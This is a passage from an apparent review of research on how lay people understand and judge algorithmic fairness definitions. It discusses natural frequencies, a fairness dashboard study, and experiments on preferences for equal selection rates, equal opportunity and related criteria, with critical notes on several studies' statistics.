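One remedy is to replace percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts of people that keep each group's size in view. Suppose a manager wants to know what share of the people Tool 1 selects from group B are qualified. With percentages, the manager knows that 30% of the group is qualified and that the tool selects 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people. The answer is

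0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 63%.

With natural frequencies, the manager knows that the tool selects 24 of the 30 qualified applicants and 14 of the 70 unqualified ones, so 24 of the 38 selected applicants are qualified. The manager does not need to multiply by the base rate, because the counts already reflect it.

On average, this change raises the share of people who solve such problems from about 4% to 24%, according to a meta-analysis cited by Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*. Individual studies have found larger or smaller effects:

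| Study | Correct with percentages or probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* | 20% | 39% |
| *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* | almost none | almost 30% |
| *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, text only | 6% | 42% |
| The same study, with a tree diagram only | 22% | 60% |

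Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Some think people learn by meeting one case after another, so counts suit the way the mind stores such information. Others think counts help because they show which people belong to which larger group, and that anything else that makes this clear should help too. The results for tree diagrams fit the second view, because a tree improved performance even when it contained probabilities.

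However, most people still fail to solve these problems when given counts. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many participants turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating, and so lost the advantage of using counts. People may also not notice that counts help. In the prenatal screening study, participants rated the information about equally useful in both forms, although hardly anyone could interpret the percentages correctly.

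These problems also differ from understanding a fairness rule, because they require one number about one group, while a fairness rule compares such numbers for two groups. Saha and colleagues had already used pictures and whole numbers of people in their second study, where the average score was not far above guessing. However, their examples for equal false negative rates showed only the qualified applicants and then which of them were rejected, with a short note that the others had received offers. Showing all four counts for each group, as in the table of the three tools, would let people see what the rule leaves out. That seems the most promising way to explain equal opportunity, but judging by the medical studies, it would still leave many people confused.

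### A dashboard for recruiters and job seekers

More time and better tools might help. Verheyden and colleagues designed a dashboard called FairAware with staff from a human resources company and tested it on 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard uses invented data on 10,000 candidates to show how an algorithm that suggests vacancies treats different groups. The researchers had built in disadvantages for women, people aged 54 or over and people who do not speak the local language.

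Two of the dashboard's four measures compare how often the algorithm suggests vacancies to each group. The first is the impact ratio, and the second compares a group's rate with the average. The other two check whether similar candidates receive the same suggestions and whether a candidate's suggestions would change if, for example, she were a man. The dashboard combines all four into an overall fairness score. None of the measures depends on who would do well in a job, so the study can't show whether people would understand equal opportunity, the definition closest to what most interviewees at the Danish job portal wanted.

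After a tutorial of about nine minutes, participants took a test, used the dashboard for about 17 minutes and then took the same test again. The median score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%. The improvement was statistically significant, but everyone had seen the questions before, and no comparison group took the test twice without using the dashboard.

These scores are also a poor guide to whether people understood the definitions. Only 16% of the marks came from questions that explicitly asked what a measure meant, while 72% involved the overall fairness score. Some questions asked people to read a diagram or match scores to the dashboard's settings.

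The questions about the impact ratio are more informative. When asked what a ratio of 0.75 means, 57% of participants chose the right answer before using the dashboard and 61% did afterwards. They then had to explain the impact ratio in their own words. Before using the dashboard, 16 of the 40 people who had chosen the right answer received no marks for their explanation, even though the options were still on the screen and copying from them could have earned half a mark. So multiple-choice questions, like those in Saha and colleagues' surveys, can make people's understanding look better than it is.

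Even specialists can get the impact ratio backwards. When discussing how misunderstandings could mislead a group, Verheyden and colleagues describe a high ratio as a sign of unfairness, although by their own definition it is a low ratio that indicates unfairness.

People did much better at identifying the group that was treated worst. When asked to pick a characteristic and name the group that faced the most bias, 42 of the 70 named the right one. Another 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female". Their test scores did not predict whether they succeeded, but the time they spent on the task did. This is probably because the dashboard displays a fairness score for each group, so people can find the lowest one without knowing how it was calculated. That is enough to notice a possible problem, but someone deciding whether a gap in selection rates is justified needs to know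 what the figures mean.

People's sense of how well they understood the dashboard correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26) and more strongly with how familiar they already felt with fairness measures (0.51). HR employees scored no better than job seekers. Verheyden and colleagues recommend adding short quizzes to such tools, which makes sense because people's confidence is a weak indicator of their understanding.

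### Whether information about bias changes decisions

People can react to information about bias without understanding it well. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues asked 1,326 Americans to choose between pairs of investment models. One model in each pair gave men and women the same return, such as 50%. The other had a higher average return but gave them different returns, such as 40% for men and 80% for women. People chose the equal model more often when they read the figures in a sentence than when they saw them in a bar chart. In another experiment, calling a model biased made people less likely to choose it, even if it was the fairer of the two.

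A label may draw people's attention to something they care about but might miss in the figures. But if a false label gets the same reaction, an institution can't take that reaction as a sign that people have understood the evidence.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, to grant or deny parole to people described in short profiles. The researchers adapted the profiles from the COMPAS data so that criminal records and reoffending did not differ by race or sex. Participants made some decisions alone, some with advice from a simulated AI system, and some with the same kind of advice and a chart of the system's racial bias. The chart showed how far the system departed from predictive parity and which group this disadvantaged.

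The advice was right only half the time, and the figures in the charts were random. Neither gave participants useful information about a particular case, so any benefit had to come from making them more careful.

The gaps between groups were smallest when people saw the charts. For example, the average difference between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates was 27 percentage points without help, 17 with advice, and 11 with both advice and a chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer than people's unaided judgements.

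However, the participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with charts. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction, and such gaps shrink as the number of decisions grows, even if nobody is biased. In the first condition each person judged only four candidates of each race, so a single extra mistake changed their accuracy for that race by 25 points. Suppose every decision had a 60% chance of being correct, close to the actual average, whatever the candidate's race. Chance alone would then produce gaps of about the size that the researchers found:

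| | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy gap by race in the study | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Average gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers. That is hard to reconcile with this calculation, in which the unequal numbers account for the whole result without any effect of the charts.

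They also report that the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% without help to 63% with the charts. The first figure is suspiciously low. Half of the candidates had reoffended and 60% of decisions were correct, so more than half of all denials must have been correct. The average across participants could be 45% only if it was pulled down by people who rarely or never denied parole. Such people would be less common over 32 decisions than over 8, so at least part of this improvement may also have nothing to do with the charts.

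Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. Participants found the version with charts harder to use, rating it 65 out of 100, compared with 76 for deciding alone. When asked about the charts, they correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and the group it disadvantaged 60% of the time. Daish and colleagues call this a high degree of understanding, but if each question had two possible answers, guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

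The study's data may still allow a better test. In the 32 decisions with charts, half the charts showed high bias and half showed low bias. If people understood the charts and acted on them, they should have followed the advice less often when the chart showed high bias. Daish and colleagues report only the overall rates of agreement with the advice, which were 57% with a chart and 59% without. That difference could easily be due to chance.

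## Which definition people's choices follow

Someone who can't explain equal opportunity may still care whether qualified people have the same chance. Several research teams have therefore studied which definition people choose, or which best fits the choices they make, with conflicting results. In one experiment, about three-quarters of participants judged algorithms as if fairness meant equal selection rates. In another, 26 participants could have applied that definition to any detail about a loan applicant, but none did.

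### Picking the more discriminatory algorithm

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, inferred people's definitions of fairness from their choices. They recruited 100 online workers for each of two scenarios, predicting whether defendants would reoffend and predicting skin cancer. In each of up to 20 tests, a participant saw ten people's race and sex, their actual outcomes, and the predictions of two algorithms that were equally accurate overall. The participant then picked the algorithm they considered more discriminatory and explained why.

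The researchers considered four definitions that might explain these choices: equal selection rates, equal accuracy, predictive parity and equal false negative rates. "Selection" here means a prediction that someone will reoffend or has a high risk of cancer.

An invented example shows how to test which definition a person follows. Three of five men and one of five women reoffended. Algorithm 1 flags four men, including the three reoffenders, and no women. Algorithm 2 flags one man and one woman, both reoffenders. Each algorithm makes two mistakes. Someone who wants equal selection rates should object to Algorithm 1, which flags 80% of the men and none of the women. Someone who wants equal accuracy should object to Algorithm 2, which makes both of its mistakes about men, while Algorithm 1 makes one about each sex.

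The inference then works as follows:

1. Each of the four definitions starts with a probability of 25%.
2. For each definition, the researchers calculate how unequally each algorithm treats the groups. Their index, I, is 0 if the groups have the same rate. With two groups, it is 0.5 if one group's rate is zero and the other's is not.
3. They assume that people follow their definition imperfectly. The probability of picking Algorithm 1 is e^(I₁) / (e^(I₁) + e^(I₂)), where I₁ and I₂ are the two algorithms' scores on the index.
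4. After each choice, they multiply the probability of each definition by the probability that its followers would have made that choice, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.
5. From 9,262 possible tests, they pick the one that should best separate the definitions that are still plausible.

In the invented test, a person who follows equal selection rates would have a 62% chance of picking Algorithm 1, compared with 38% for a person who follows equal accuracy. A single choice is therefore weak evidence. But if these were the only two possible definitions, three such choices in a row would raise the probability that the person follows equal selection rates from 50% to 82%. The researchers matched a person with a definition once its probability passed 80%.

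| Definition matched | Reoffending | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Predictive parity | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| No match | 14% | 24% |

This surprised the researchers, who had predicted that most people would follow equal error rates in the reoffending scenario and equal accuracy in the cancer scenario.

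### Whether people were only counting

A participant could have produced this result by counting how many people in each group the algorithm flagged. In the invented test, someone who sees that Algorithm 1 flags four men and no women may call it discriminatory without checking who reoffended. The inference would still match that person with equal selection rates. In a typical explanation, one participant in this group objected that an algorithm predicted only Black women would reoffend, but did not mention whether the predictions were correct.

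Srivastava and colleagues can rule out careless clicking, because when they simulated people who answered at random, the procedure did not often match them with equal selection rates. But this check can't detect counting, because people who count answer consistently.

A version with drop-down menus offers a better check because it displayed the gap between groups under each definition, so nobody had to calculate anything. Twenty people used it in each scenario. In the reoffending scenario, 17 still matched equal selection rates, which suggests that the effort of calculating was not the main reason. In the cancer scenario only nine did, a larger drop from 73% than chance would readily produce. Nine out of 20 is not a majority, although Srivastava and colleagues write that most participants still followed equal selection rates. Some people may also have counted first and looked at the menus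 only to justify their choice.

Srivastava and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 50 people per scenario, removing equal selection rates from the candidate definitions and adding two others. This time, about half of the participants made choices that matched none of the definitions. The researchers take this as further support for their finding, since the remaining definitions explained people's choices poorly.

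However, the choices of 32% of participants in the repeat's reoffending scenario matched equal false positive rates, which had not been a candidate in the main experiment. ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS was based on this measure. An algorithm that wrongly flags more Black defendants will often flag more Black defendants in total, so some people who objected to false alarms may have been matched with equal selection rates in the main experiment. The opposite mistake was possible in the repeat, which left out equal selection rates, so people who followed that definition could only be matched with a different one or with none.

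The experiment is therefore good evidence that people notice unequal totals when they look at predictions, but weaker evidence that they would defend equal selection rates as a principle.

### Comparing finished rates

In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked 502 online workers to imagine a city choosing a model to decide who gets bail. Each person saw bar charts of the rates for two models, so they didn't need to count. Each model treated Black and white defendants equally on one measure and unequally on another, and the measure that was equal in the first model was unequal in the second.

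The researchers used four properties: accuracy, the false positive rate, the chance of getting bail, and whether the model used race. They explained a false positive as a defendant whom the model mistakenly denied bail. Equal chances of getting bail mean equal selection rates. The four properties make six pairs, and each pair had two versions, one in which the unequal rates disadvantaged Black defendants and one in which they disadvantaged white defendants. About 40 people saw each of the 12 versions.

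| Alternative to equal false positive rates | Group the unequal rate disadvantaged | Preferred equal false positive rates | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | White defendants | 54% | 15% |
| Equal accuracy | Black defendants | 57% | 18% |
| Equal selection rates | White defendants | 47% | 16% |

When the unequal rates disadvantaged Black defendants, people had no significant preference between equal false positive rates and equal selection rates. The differences between the two versions were also not significant, so Harrison and colleagues could not show that responses depended on which race was worse off.

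In the comparison with accuracy, some people may also have preferred the model with equal false positive rates because it made fewer mistakes overall. It was right 79% of the time for one race and 53% for the other, while the model with equal accuracy was right 61% of the time for each. The comparison with equal selection rates doesn't have this problem, since the equal rates were close to the average of the unequal ones. Its result is therefore more informative, although it appeared in only one of the two versions.

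Opinions were divided throughout. In the nine versions without a significant preference, at least 24% of participants favoured each model. In eight of the 12 versions, people significantly preferred a human judge to either model, so many were choosing between two models they did not want.

Participants also took "fair" to mean more than equality between groups. One participant thought a model was not biased because it mistakenly denied bail to 35% of each race, but still considered it only somewhat fair because its mistakes hurt so many people. Srivastava and colleagues had asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. That wording may have directed people's attention to differences between groups and away from the number of mistakes.

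### Choosing among worded rules

People seem to favor equal selection rates less when an alternative rule explicitly mentions qualifications. In *Human perceptions of fairness*, Sengewald, Schlichter and colleagues (2023) tested equal selection rates, equal opportunity and equalized odds with 258 people, using an algorithm that invites applicants to job interviews. Participants considered equal selection rates less fair than a more complex rule that accounted for whether the invited applicants were eligible.

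Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, had time to ask for reasons. They interviewed eight social work students and four parents for about 90 minutes each. The subject was an algorithm that helps hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. Using invented cases based on real records, the researchers asked whether a fair algorithm should:

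- ignore a characteristic, such as the family's race;
- flag the same share of each group as high risk;
- be equally accurate at identifying high-risk and low-risk cases in each group.

Participants answered questions about five characteristics and could agree with more than one rule. Equalized odds received support in 67% of the answers, equal selection rates in 43%, and ignoring the characteristic in 42%. These percentages come from only 12 participants, and the same eight supported equalized odds for all five characteristics.

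Support for equal selection rates depended on the characteristic. Seven people wanted them for boys and girls, six for families of different races, and only three for children of different ages. One student pointed out that a child too young to talk is at higher risk. This suggests people are less likely to want equal selection rates when they see a good reason for base rates to differ. Another student wanted similar rates but would accept a gap "as long as you're still detecting fairly".

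In the largest survey, no single rule was the most popular in every country. Sasaki and colleagues asked 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States to choose a rule for hiring, for school art awards and for employee awards. The options were equal numbers from each group, equal selection rates, equal opportunity, equalized odds, or a different rule. Equal numbers was the most common choice in France, and equal opportunity was the most common in Japan and the United States. In China, the most common choice depended on the scenario, but equalized odds was the most common overall.

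These results cover only the 1,533 people who correctly answered at least four of the eight comprehension questions:

| | China | France | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who passed, out of 1,000 | 512 | 241 | 496 | 284 |
| Share of passes that could be lucky guesses | 12% | 40% | 13% | 32% |
| Chose the same rule in all three scenarios | 37% | 35% | 40% | 30% |

The second row follows from the test's format. Each question had four options, so someone who guessed every time would have an 11% chance of getting at least four right. If everyone who didn't understand the rules guessed, and everyone else passed, about 97 of the 241 French participants who passed would have been guessing. The real number could be lower, because people who misunderstand a question may consistently choose the same wrong answer.

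Excluding those who failed was reasonable, since a person's choice between rules is weak evidence of their preference if they don't know what the rules require. But it removed 62% of the sample, including three-quarters of the French participants, and probably not at random. Saha and colleagues found that more educated people understood the rules better and that people who understood equal selection rates tended to like them less. The exclusion may therefore have reduced support for the simplest rules. Sasaki and colleagues found that even among those who passed, people who had not finished high school often chose equal numbers.

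Sasaki and colleagues suggest that French participants' preference for equal numbers reflects affirmative action in France, but they also note that equal numbers is the easiest rule to understand and was listed first. Those last two explanations are hard to dismiss because so few French participants passed. When French participants rated the rules separately, they agreed with all four about equally.

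A mistake in the questionnaire also complicates the results for equal selection rates. The published English version defines the rule as selecting the same number from each group, which repeats the definition of equal numbers, but the example below it is correct. If participants saw this version, the contradiction may have confused those who read it carefully.

Most participants did not choose the same rule in all three scenarios, though more did than the 4% expected from random choices among five equally popular options. Even in the two scenarios that both involved rewarding men and women for sales, only about half chose the same rule. Many participants probably had no firm preference for one definition.

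### When people can see individuals

Other researchers have asked how to treat particular people instead of how to compare groups. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, described two people who each wanted $50,000 from a loan officer who had only $50,000 to lend. Participants knew how reliably each applicant repaid loans. They rated the fairness of giving everything to the better applicant, dividing the money equally, and dividing it in proportion to the two repayment rates. A group of 200 people made these ratings without knowing the applicants' race or sex:

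| Repayment rates | Proportional division | Fairer than an equal division? | Fairer than giving everything to the better applicant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 and $23,810 | No clear difference | Yes |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 and $18,182 | Yes | Yes |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 | Yes | No clear difference |
| 100% and 20% | $41,667 and $8,333 | Yes | No clear difference |

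Saxena and colleagues conclude that people generally prefer to divide the money by merit. However, the proportional division always lies between the other two, so people who like compromises would also choose it. For the two closest applicants, the proportional and equal divisions are almost the same, which probably explains why people saw little difference between them.

In two further experiments, with 1,800 people each, participants also learned the applicants' race in one and their sex in the other. Participants considered the proportional division fairer than giving the better applicant everything, whatever the repayment rates, if that applicant was white, but only for the two pairs with the closest rates if that applicant was Black. For the two pairs with the widest gaps in repayment rates, they also considered giving everything to the better applicant fairer than an equal split, but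 only if that applicant was Black or, in the other experiment, a woman. Saxena and colleagues see this as support for affirmative action.

These results show that a person's group can matter to people even when they know individual merit. But the results can't show which group definition of fairness people prefer, because nobody compared selection or error rates.

People also rely on individual merit when they judge rankings. Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, asked 480 people to rate the fairness of scholarship rankings of eight students, with $8,000 for the top student and $1,000 for the last. Participants saw everyone's grades and strongly favoured rankings close to grade order. They also preferred a fairness measure that checks whether each group has its share of the top places to one that weights every position equally. Both measures adapt equal selection rates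 to rankings. Alkhathlan, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring “Just Noticeable” Group Fairness in Rankings*, collected over 170,000 forced choices from 224 people and found cases in which these measures did not match people's perceptions of fairness.

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, gave people much more freedom. Their participants, who had no training in AI, spent nearly two hours assessing a credit-rating model. Each person chose which details about applicants mattered for fairness, such as age or sex, and then chose a definition for each detail. They could use any of eight definitions, which the system presented with descriptions, charts and individual cases, or invent their own.

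The 26 people whose choices the researchers analysed made 128 such pairings:

| Definition | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| A rule of the participant's own | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional parity | 18 |
| Similar results for similar people | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Predictive parity or equal false positive rates | 3 |
| Equal selection rates | 0 |

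Counterfactual fairness, as the system presented it, requires a person's result to stay the same when only one detail changes. A woman rated as having good credit should get the same rating if her record listed her as a man. Participants often chose this definition for details they considered irrelevant, such as age or whether the applicant had a telephone. The definition is easy to understand, but changing one entry shows only whether the model uses that entry directly. It would not detect a model that uses other details as a proxy for the applicant's sex.

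Most of the rules that participants wrote themselves combined existing definitions. One person wanted both the same result whatever the number of dependants and equal opportunity for people who could actually afford a loan. Of the 26 participants, 20 used different definitions for different details, so asking each for a single favourite would have missed much of what they thought.

The figures need caution because they count pairings rather than people, and one person could contribute as many as 11. Luo and colleagues also left out four people who thought the model should simply use the facts that show whether someone can afford a loan, and removed some answers from three others who wanted the model to ignore certain details. They did so because they were studying the fairness of results, not the choice of inputs. But to an applicant, fairness may simply mean being judged on relevant facts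 alone.

### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Decision | What people judged | Information about merit | Strongest support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 100 per scenario | Sentencing, cancer treatment | Predictions for ten people | Each person's true outcome | Equal selection rates |
| Harrison and colleagues | 502 | Bail | Charts of group rates | Built into some of the rates | Equal false positive rates, in three versions |
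| Sengewald and colleagues | 258 | Job interviews | Definitions applied to invitations | Eligibility, under some rules | A rule that considers eligibility |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 | Child-abuse investigations | Rules in words and pictures | True risk, shown in the pictures | Equalized odds |
| Sasaki and colleagues | 1,533 of 4,000 | Jobs and awards | Rules in words, with examples | Qualifications, under two rules | Differs by country |
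| Saxena and colleagues | 3,800 | Loans | Ways to divide money | Each applicant's repayment rate | Shares in proportion to merit |
| Alkhathlan and colleagues, 2024 | 480 | Scholarships | Rankings of eight students | Each student's grade | Order of grades |
| Luo and colleagues | 26 | Credit ratings | Definitions, explained with real cases | Each applicant's true credit rating | Counterfactual fairness and people's own rules |

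How easily people can use information about who is qualified seems to matter more than whether they have it. Srivastava and colleagues showed participants the true outcome for all ten people, and most chose as if it didn't matter. This does not fit the explanation that people fall back on equal selection rates when they don't know who is qualified. Comparing two grades is quick, but to compare false positive rates in Srivastava's tests, participants had to pick out the people who did not reoffend, count how many of them each algorithm had flagged, and repeat this for each group. Harrison and colleagues did that work for their participants, who then preferred equal false positive rates to equal selection rates in one of the two versions.

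People's judgments can also depend on how the same kind of information is displayed. In an experiment with 80 people, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) found that the choice of visualisation significantly changed how fair predictions seemed (*Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*).

People's choices also depend on whether they judge results or rules. A rule that gives qualified people the same chance sounds right almost by definition, and its wording does not show what results it produces. If applicants in the running example saw only Tool 2's shortlist, with 60 people from group A and 30 from group B, many would probably call it discriminatory. If they heard instead that the tool selects 80% of the qualified people in each group, many of the same applicants would probably approve. Both reactions can be sincere and consistent,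 because people may treat unequal totals as a warning sign without believing that fairness always requires equal totals. Several people at the Danish job portal wanted equal chances for qualified candidates, and some of those interviewed proposed checking a shortlist by comparing its make-up with that of the pool.

Some disagreements come from the options researchers offered. Participants' choices in Srivastava's main experiment could not match equal false positive rates, and Harrison's participants could not choose equal opportunity. Only Cheng and Harrison let people choose to ignore race, while Luo and colleagues removed answers of that kind. Only Srivastava and Luo offered predictive parity, and almost nobody followed it in either study. None of these researchers tested calibration within groups, so there is hardly any evidence about how lay people regard the one criterion that Hedden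 thinks fairness might require.

Whether the decision is a benefit or a penalty can't explain the conflict between Srivastava and Harrison, because both studies asked about defendants. It may explain why people care about different mistakes in different settings. In Harrison's study, a false positive kept someone in jail who would have come to court, and people wanted false positive rates to be equal. For jobs and awards, the comparable injustice is rejecting someone qualified, and equal opportunity did well in Japan and the United States. Both preferences could come from a wish to protect people who don't deserve a bad result. The cancer scenario fits this explanation less well. Missing a cancer can kill someone, but when Srivastava and colleagues removed equal selection rates from the comparison, no participant's choices matched equal false negative rates.

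Child welfare is harder to classify, because a high-risk flag can bring help to a child and an unwelcome investigation to the family. A social work student interviewed by Cheng and colleagues wanted the algorithm to give priority to people of colour because it should help those who need it. A parent worried that letting the algorithm consider race would allow systemic racism. They disagreed about how the algorithm should treat race, but they may also have had different ideas about whether it was providing help or triggering investigations.

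A more decisive experiment would ask the same people to judge both results and rules. Researchers could first show them the three tools' shortlists, then reveal how many qualified people each tool rejected, and finally explain the definitions. If people objected to Tool 2 at first but accepted it once they saw the rejected applicants, Srivastava's result would mostly reflect what people notice. If they still objected, that would be much stronger evidence that they want equal selection rates.

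## What changes lay judgements of unequal chances

Other experiments show people an unequal result and vary the facts around it, such as why the groups differ, what would have to be given up for equality, or which group loses. Some of these facts change people's judgements a great deal, so these experiments give a better idea of what people object to than asking them to choose between definitions.

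### The source of the gap

In spring 2017, 82 students at Maastricht University judged ways of dividing ten lottery tickets for a €10 prize between two other people. One person always got nine tickets and the other got one, so their chances of winning were 90% and 10%, and the divisions differed only in the reason for the split.

The students considered the division much fairer when the nine tickets went to the person who had worked harder at a dull computer task, done better in a quiz or helped someone in need than when they went to the man, the taller person, the lighter-skinned person or the one with richer parents. They also tended to rate a reason as fairer the more control they thought people had over it. This correlation was positive for 95% of the 79 students whose answers varied enough to calculate it.

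The exception was a die roll, which the students rated about as fair as effort even though nobody controls it. Before the roll, both people have the same chance of getting the nine tickets, so each has a 50% chance of the prize. Someone who sees no reason to favour either person can therefore consistently accept a die roll and reject height as ways to allocate the tickets.

The students thought it fairer to favour the darker-skinned person, or the one with poorer parents, than to do the reverse. But they thought this was less fair than rewarding effort, and they thought favouring the woman was no fairer than favouring the man.

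A rule can be neutral on its face but exclude more people from one group, as Duke Power's education requirement did. Employers use such rules more often than they openly base chances on skin colour or parental income, which is rare. *I'm going to choose a Hibble* reports four experiments in which both adults and children recognized the moral problem with these rules. But people accepted the rules more readily when given a strong justification, much as a court accepts a practice that an employer can show is related to the job. Conservatives and people whose own group the rule did not affect were also more accepting.

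With an algorithm, the cause of a gap may be that one group's cases are harder to predict or that the developers collected too little data about them. The experiment in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* used a system that detects cancer in patients of two races, called A and B. Participants saw how accurate a model was when its developers trained it on one race alone, for example 88% for race A and 78% for race B. They also saw how much training data there was for each race. They then rated the fairness of three versions of the final system, which were:

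- 88% accurate for both races;
- 83% accurate for both races;
- 88% accurate for race A and 78% for race B.

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred a final system that was equally accurate for both races. When they knew nothing about the separate models, they preferred the equal system with the higher accuracy. But when the separate models differed by ten points, the version that kept the difference got the highest average rating. It rated clearly higher than the version that split the difference, but its lead over the version with the higher accuracy for both races was significant in only three of four comparisons, even by a lenient standard.

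That second preference is strange, because the system with 88% accuracy for both races is more accurate for race B than the unequal system and equally accurate for race A, so preferring the unequal system protects nobody. Perhaps the participants who did so doubted that 88% accuracy was possible for race B. They may also have favoured the option that repeated the figures in the question, a kind of anchoring that the researchers mention.

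The amount of data for each race also seemed to matter. When the model was worse for the race with less data, a problem that better data collection might fix, the unequal system still had the highest average rating, but its lead was not statistically significant. When the model was worse for the race with more data, the task itself was probably harder for that race, and the unequal system had a significant lead in three of four comparisons. This fits the idea that people are more accepting of a gap when nobody is to blame for it, but the researchers report no direct test of whether the two situations differed.

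The participants were also hardly lay people. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists in a department of electrical engineering and computer science, graduate dormitories, and LinkedIn groups for practising data science interviews. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 85 met the inclusion criteria, and 52 of those rated their own knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. Such people have probably seen gaps in accuracy that had innocent causes, so someone who knows only that the hospital's system works worse for one race may be less forgiving than they were.

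### Judging individuals by group statistics

People may believe a statistic about a group and still refuse to use it. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call a statistic a "forbidden base rate" if it would improve a prediction but using it would deeply offend a religious or political community.

In one experiment, 199 students read about an insurer deciding whether to cover houses in six towns. Fire or burglary damaged 10% of houses a year in three of the towns and less than 1% in the other three. Some students also read that the high-risk towns were 85% Black and the low-risk towns 85% white. Others read nothing about race, and a later group read that the high-risk towns were mostly white.

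The effect of this information depended on students' views about race, which the researchers had measured beforehand. Racial liberals who read that the high-risk towns were mostly Black rated charging the same price everywhere 6.6 out of 9 on average, compared with 4.9 for moderates who read the same. Liberals who read that the high-risk towns were mostly white rated a single price significantly lower. Conservatives gave similar answers whether these towns were mostly Black or mostly white, so the researchers found no sign that conservatives were using risk as an excuse to charge Black homeowners more.

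Liberals were more likely than other students to say that the company should not use the risk figures, whether or not they were true, but they did not dispute the figures more. Their objection was therefore moral, and a more careful statistical study of the towns would not have answered it.

In another experiment, participants set the price themselves, playing insurance agents in Columbus, Ohio. Their client was a homeowner in a zone where one house in a hundred suffers fire damage each year. A price of $1,000 would reflect the zone's risk, while a single price for the whole city would be $430. After naming a price, some participants learned that 70% of people in the high-risk zone were Black, compared with 10% in the low-risk zone. This information did not change the risk to the house, but participants who received it could revise their price. Of these, 27 of the 52 racial liberals did so,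 along with 9 of the 40 moderates and 2 of the 48 conservatives. Among those who lowered the price, the more liberal made larger cuts.

In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, then asked which of them was more likely to be a doctor. Of the participants, 93% answered that the two were equally likely.

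Bayes' theorem gives a different answer, because most American doctors are men and nurses also perform some minor surgery. Suppose a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and doctors are ten times as likely as nurses to perform surgery. Before seeing either at work, we think there is an 80% chance that the man is the doctor. If we see the man operate, the odds that he is the doctor rise from 4:1 to 40:1, a probability of 98%. If we see the woman operate, the odds that she is the doctor rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 71%.

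Participants strongly disliked a person who reasoned this way. On average, they rated the person's statement 2.3 out of 7 for how fair, just, accurate and intelligent it was. In a further experiment, the description specified that the person who was not the doctor was a nurse, and participants could share 30 cents with the person who had made the judgement. They gave an average of 4 cents to someone who thought the man was more likely to be the doctor, and 10 cents to someone who thought the two were equally likely.

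Yet when Cao and colleagues asked people to estimate the probability themselves, the answers were higher for the man, as the theorem requires. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Social Judgments Reveal a Tension Between Morals and Statistics*, Cao concludes that people are further from their own values than they might think. That may be too harsh, because each participant first heard about either a man or a woman, so nobody had to give two unequal numbers together for these estimates. The unequal treatment appears only when the averages are compared. The same could easily happen in hiring, where a manager who reads one CV at a time may discount the women's without making a comparison that would seem unfair.

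People also condemned such judgements less for some jobs than for others. When the question was about a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker, at least a third of participants agreed that the man was more likely to have the job, and participants rated someone who thought so as neutral or slightly negative. Butchers and doctors include similar shares of men, so the statistics cannot fully explain the difference. Cao and colleagues suggest that the status of the job or the strength of efforts to bring women into it may matter.

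Calibration within groups sometimes requires scores to take group membership into account. Many people would probably object if a hospital gave women lower scores than men with identical records, even if that made the scores more accurate. They might react differently if a court did the same to avoid overstating women's risk of reoffending, because the women would benefit.

### What people will pay for equality

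In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked 1,975 Americans to choose between two kinds of algorithm for loans, insurance or health care. An "equal treatment" algorithm ignored characteristics such as race and sex but made more mistakes about one group. An "equal impact" algorithm removed that difference but was less accurate overall. Each person made 12 choices in a conjoint experiment, in which the researchers varied the details at random to see how much each one mattered.

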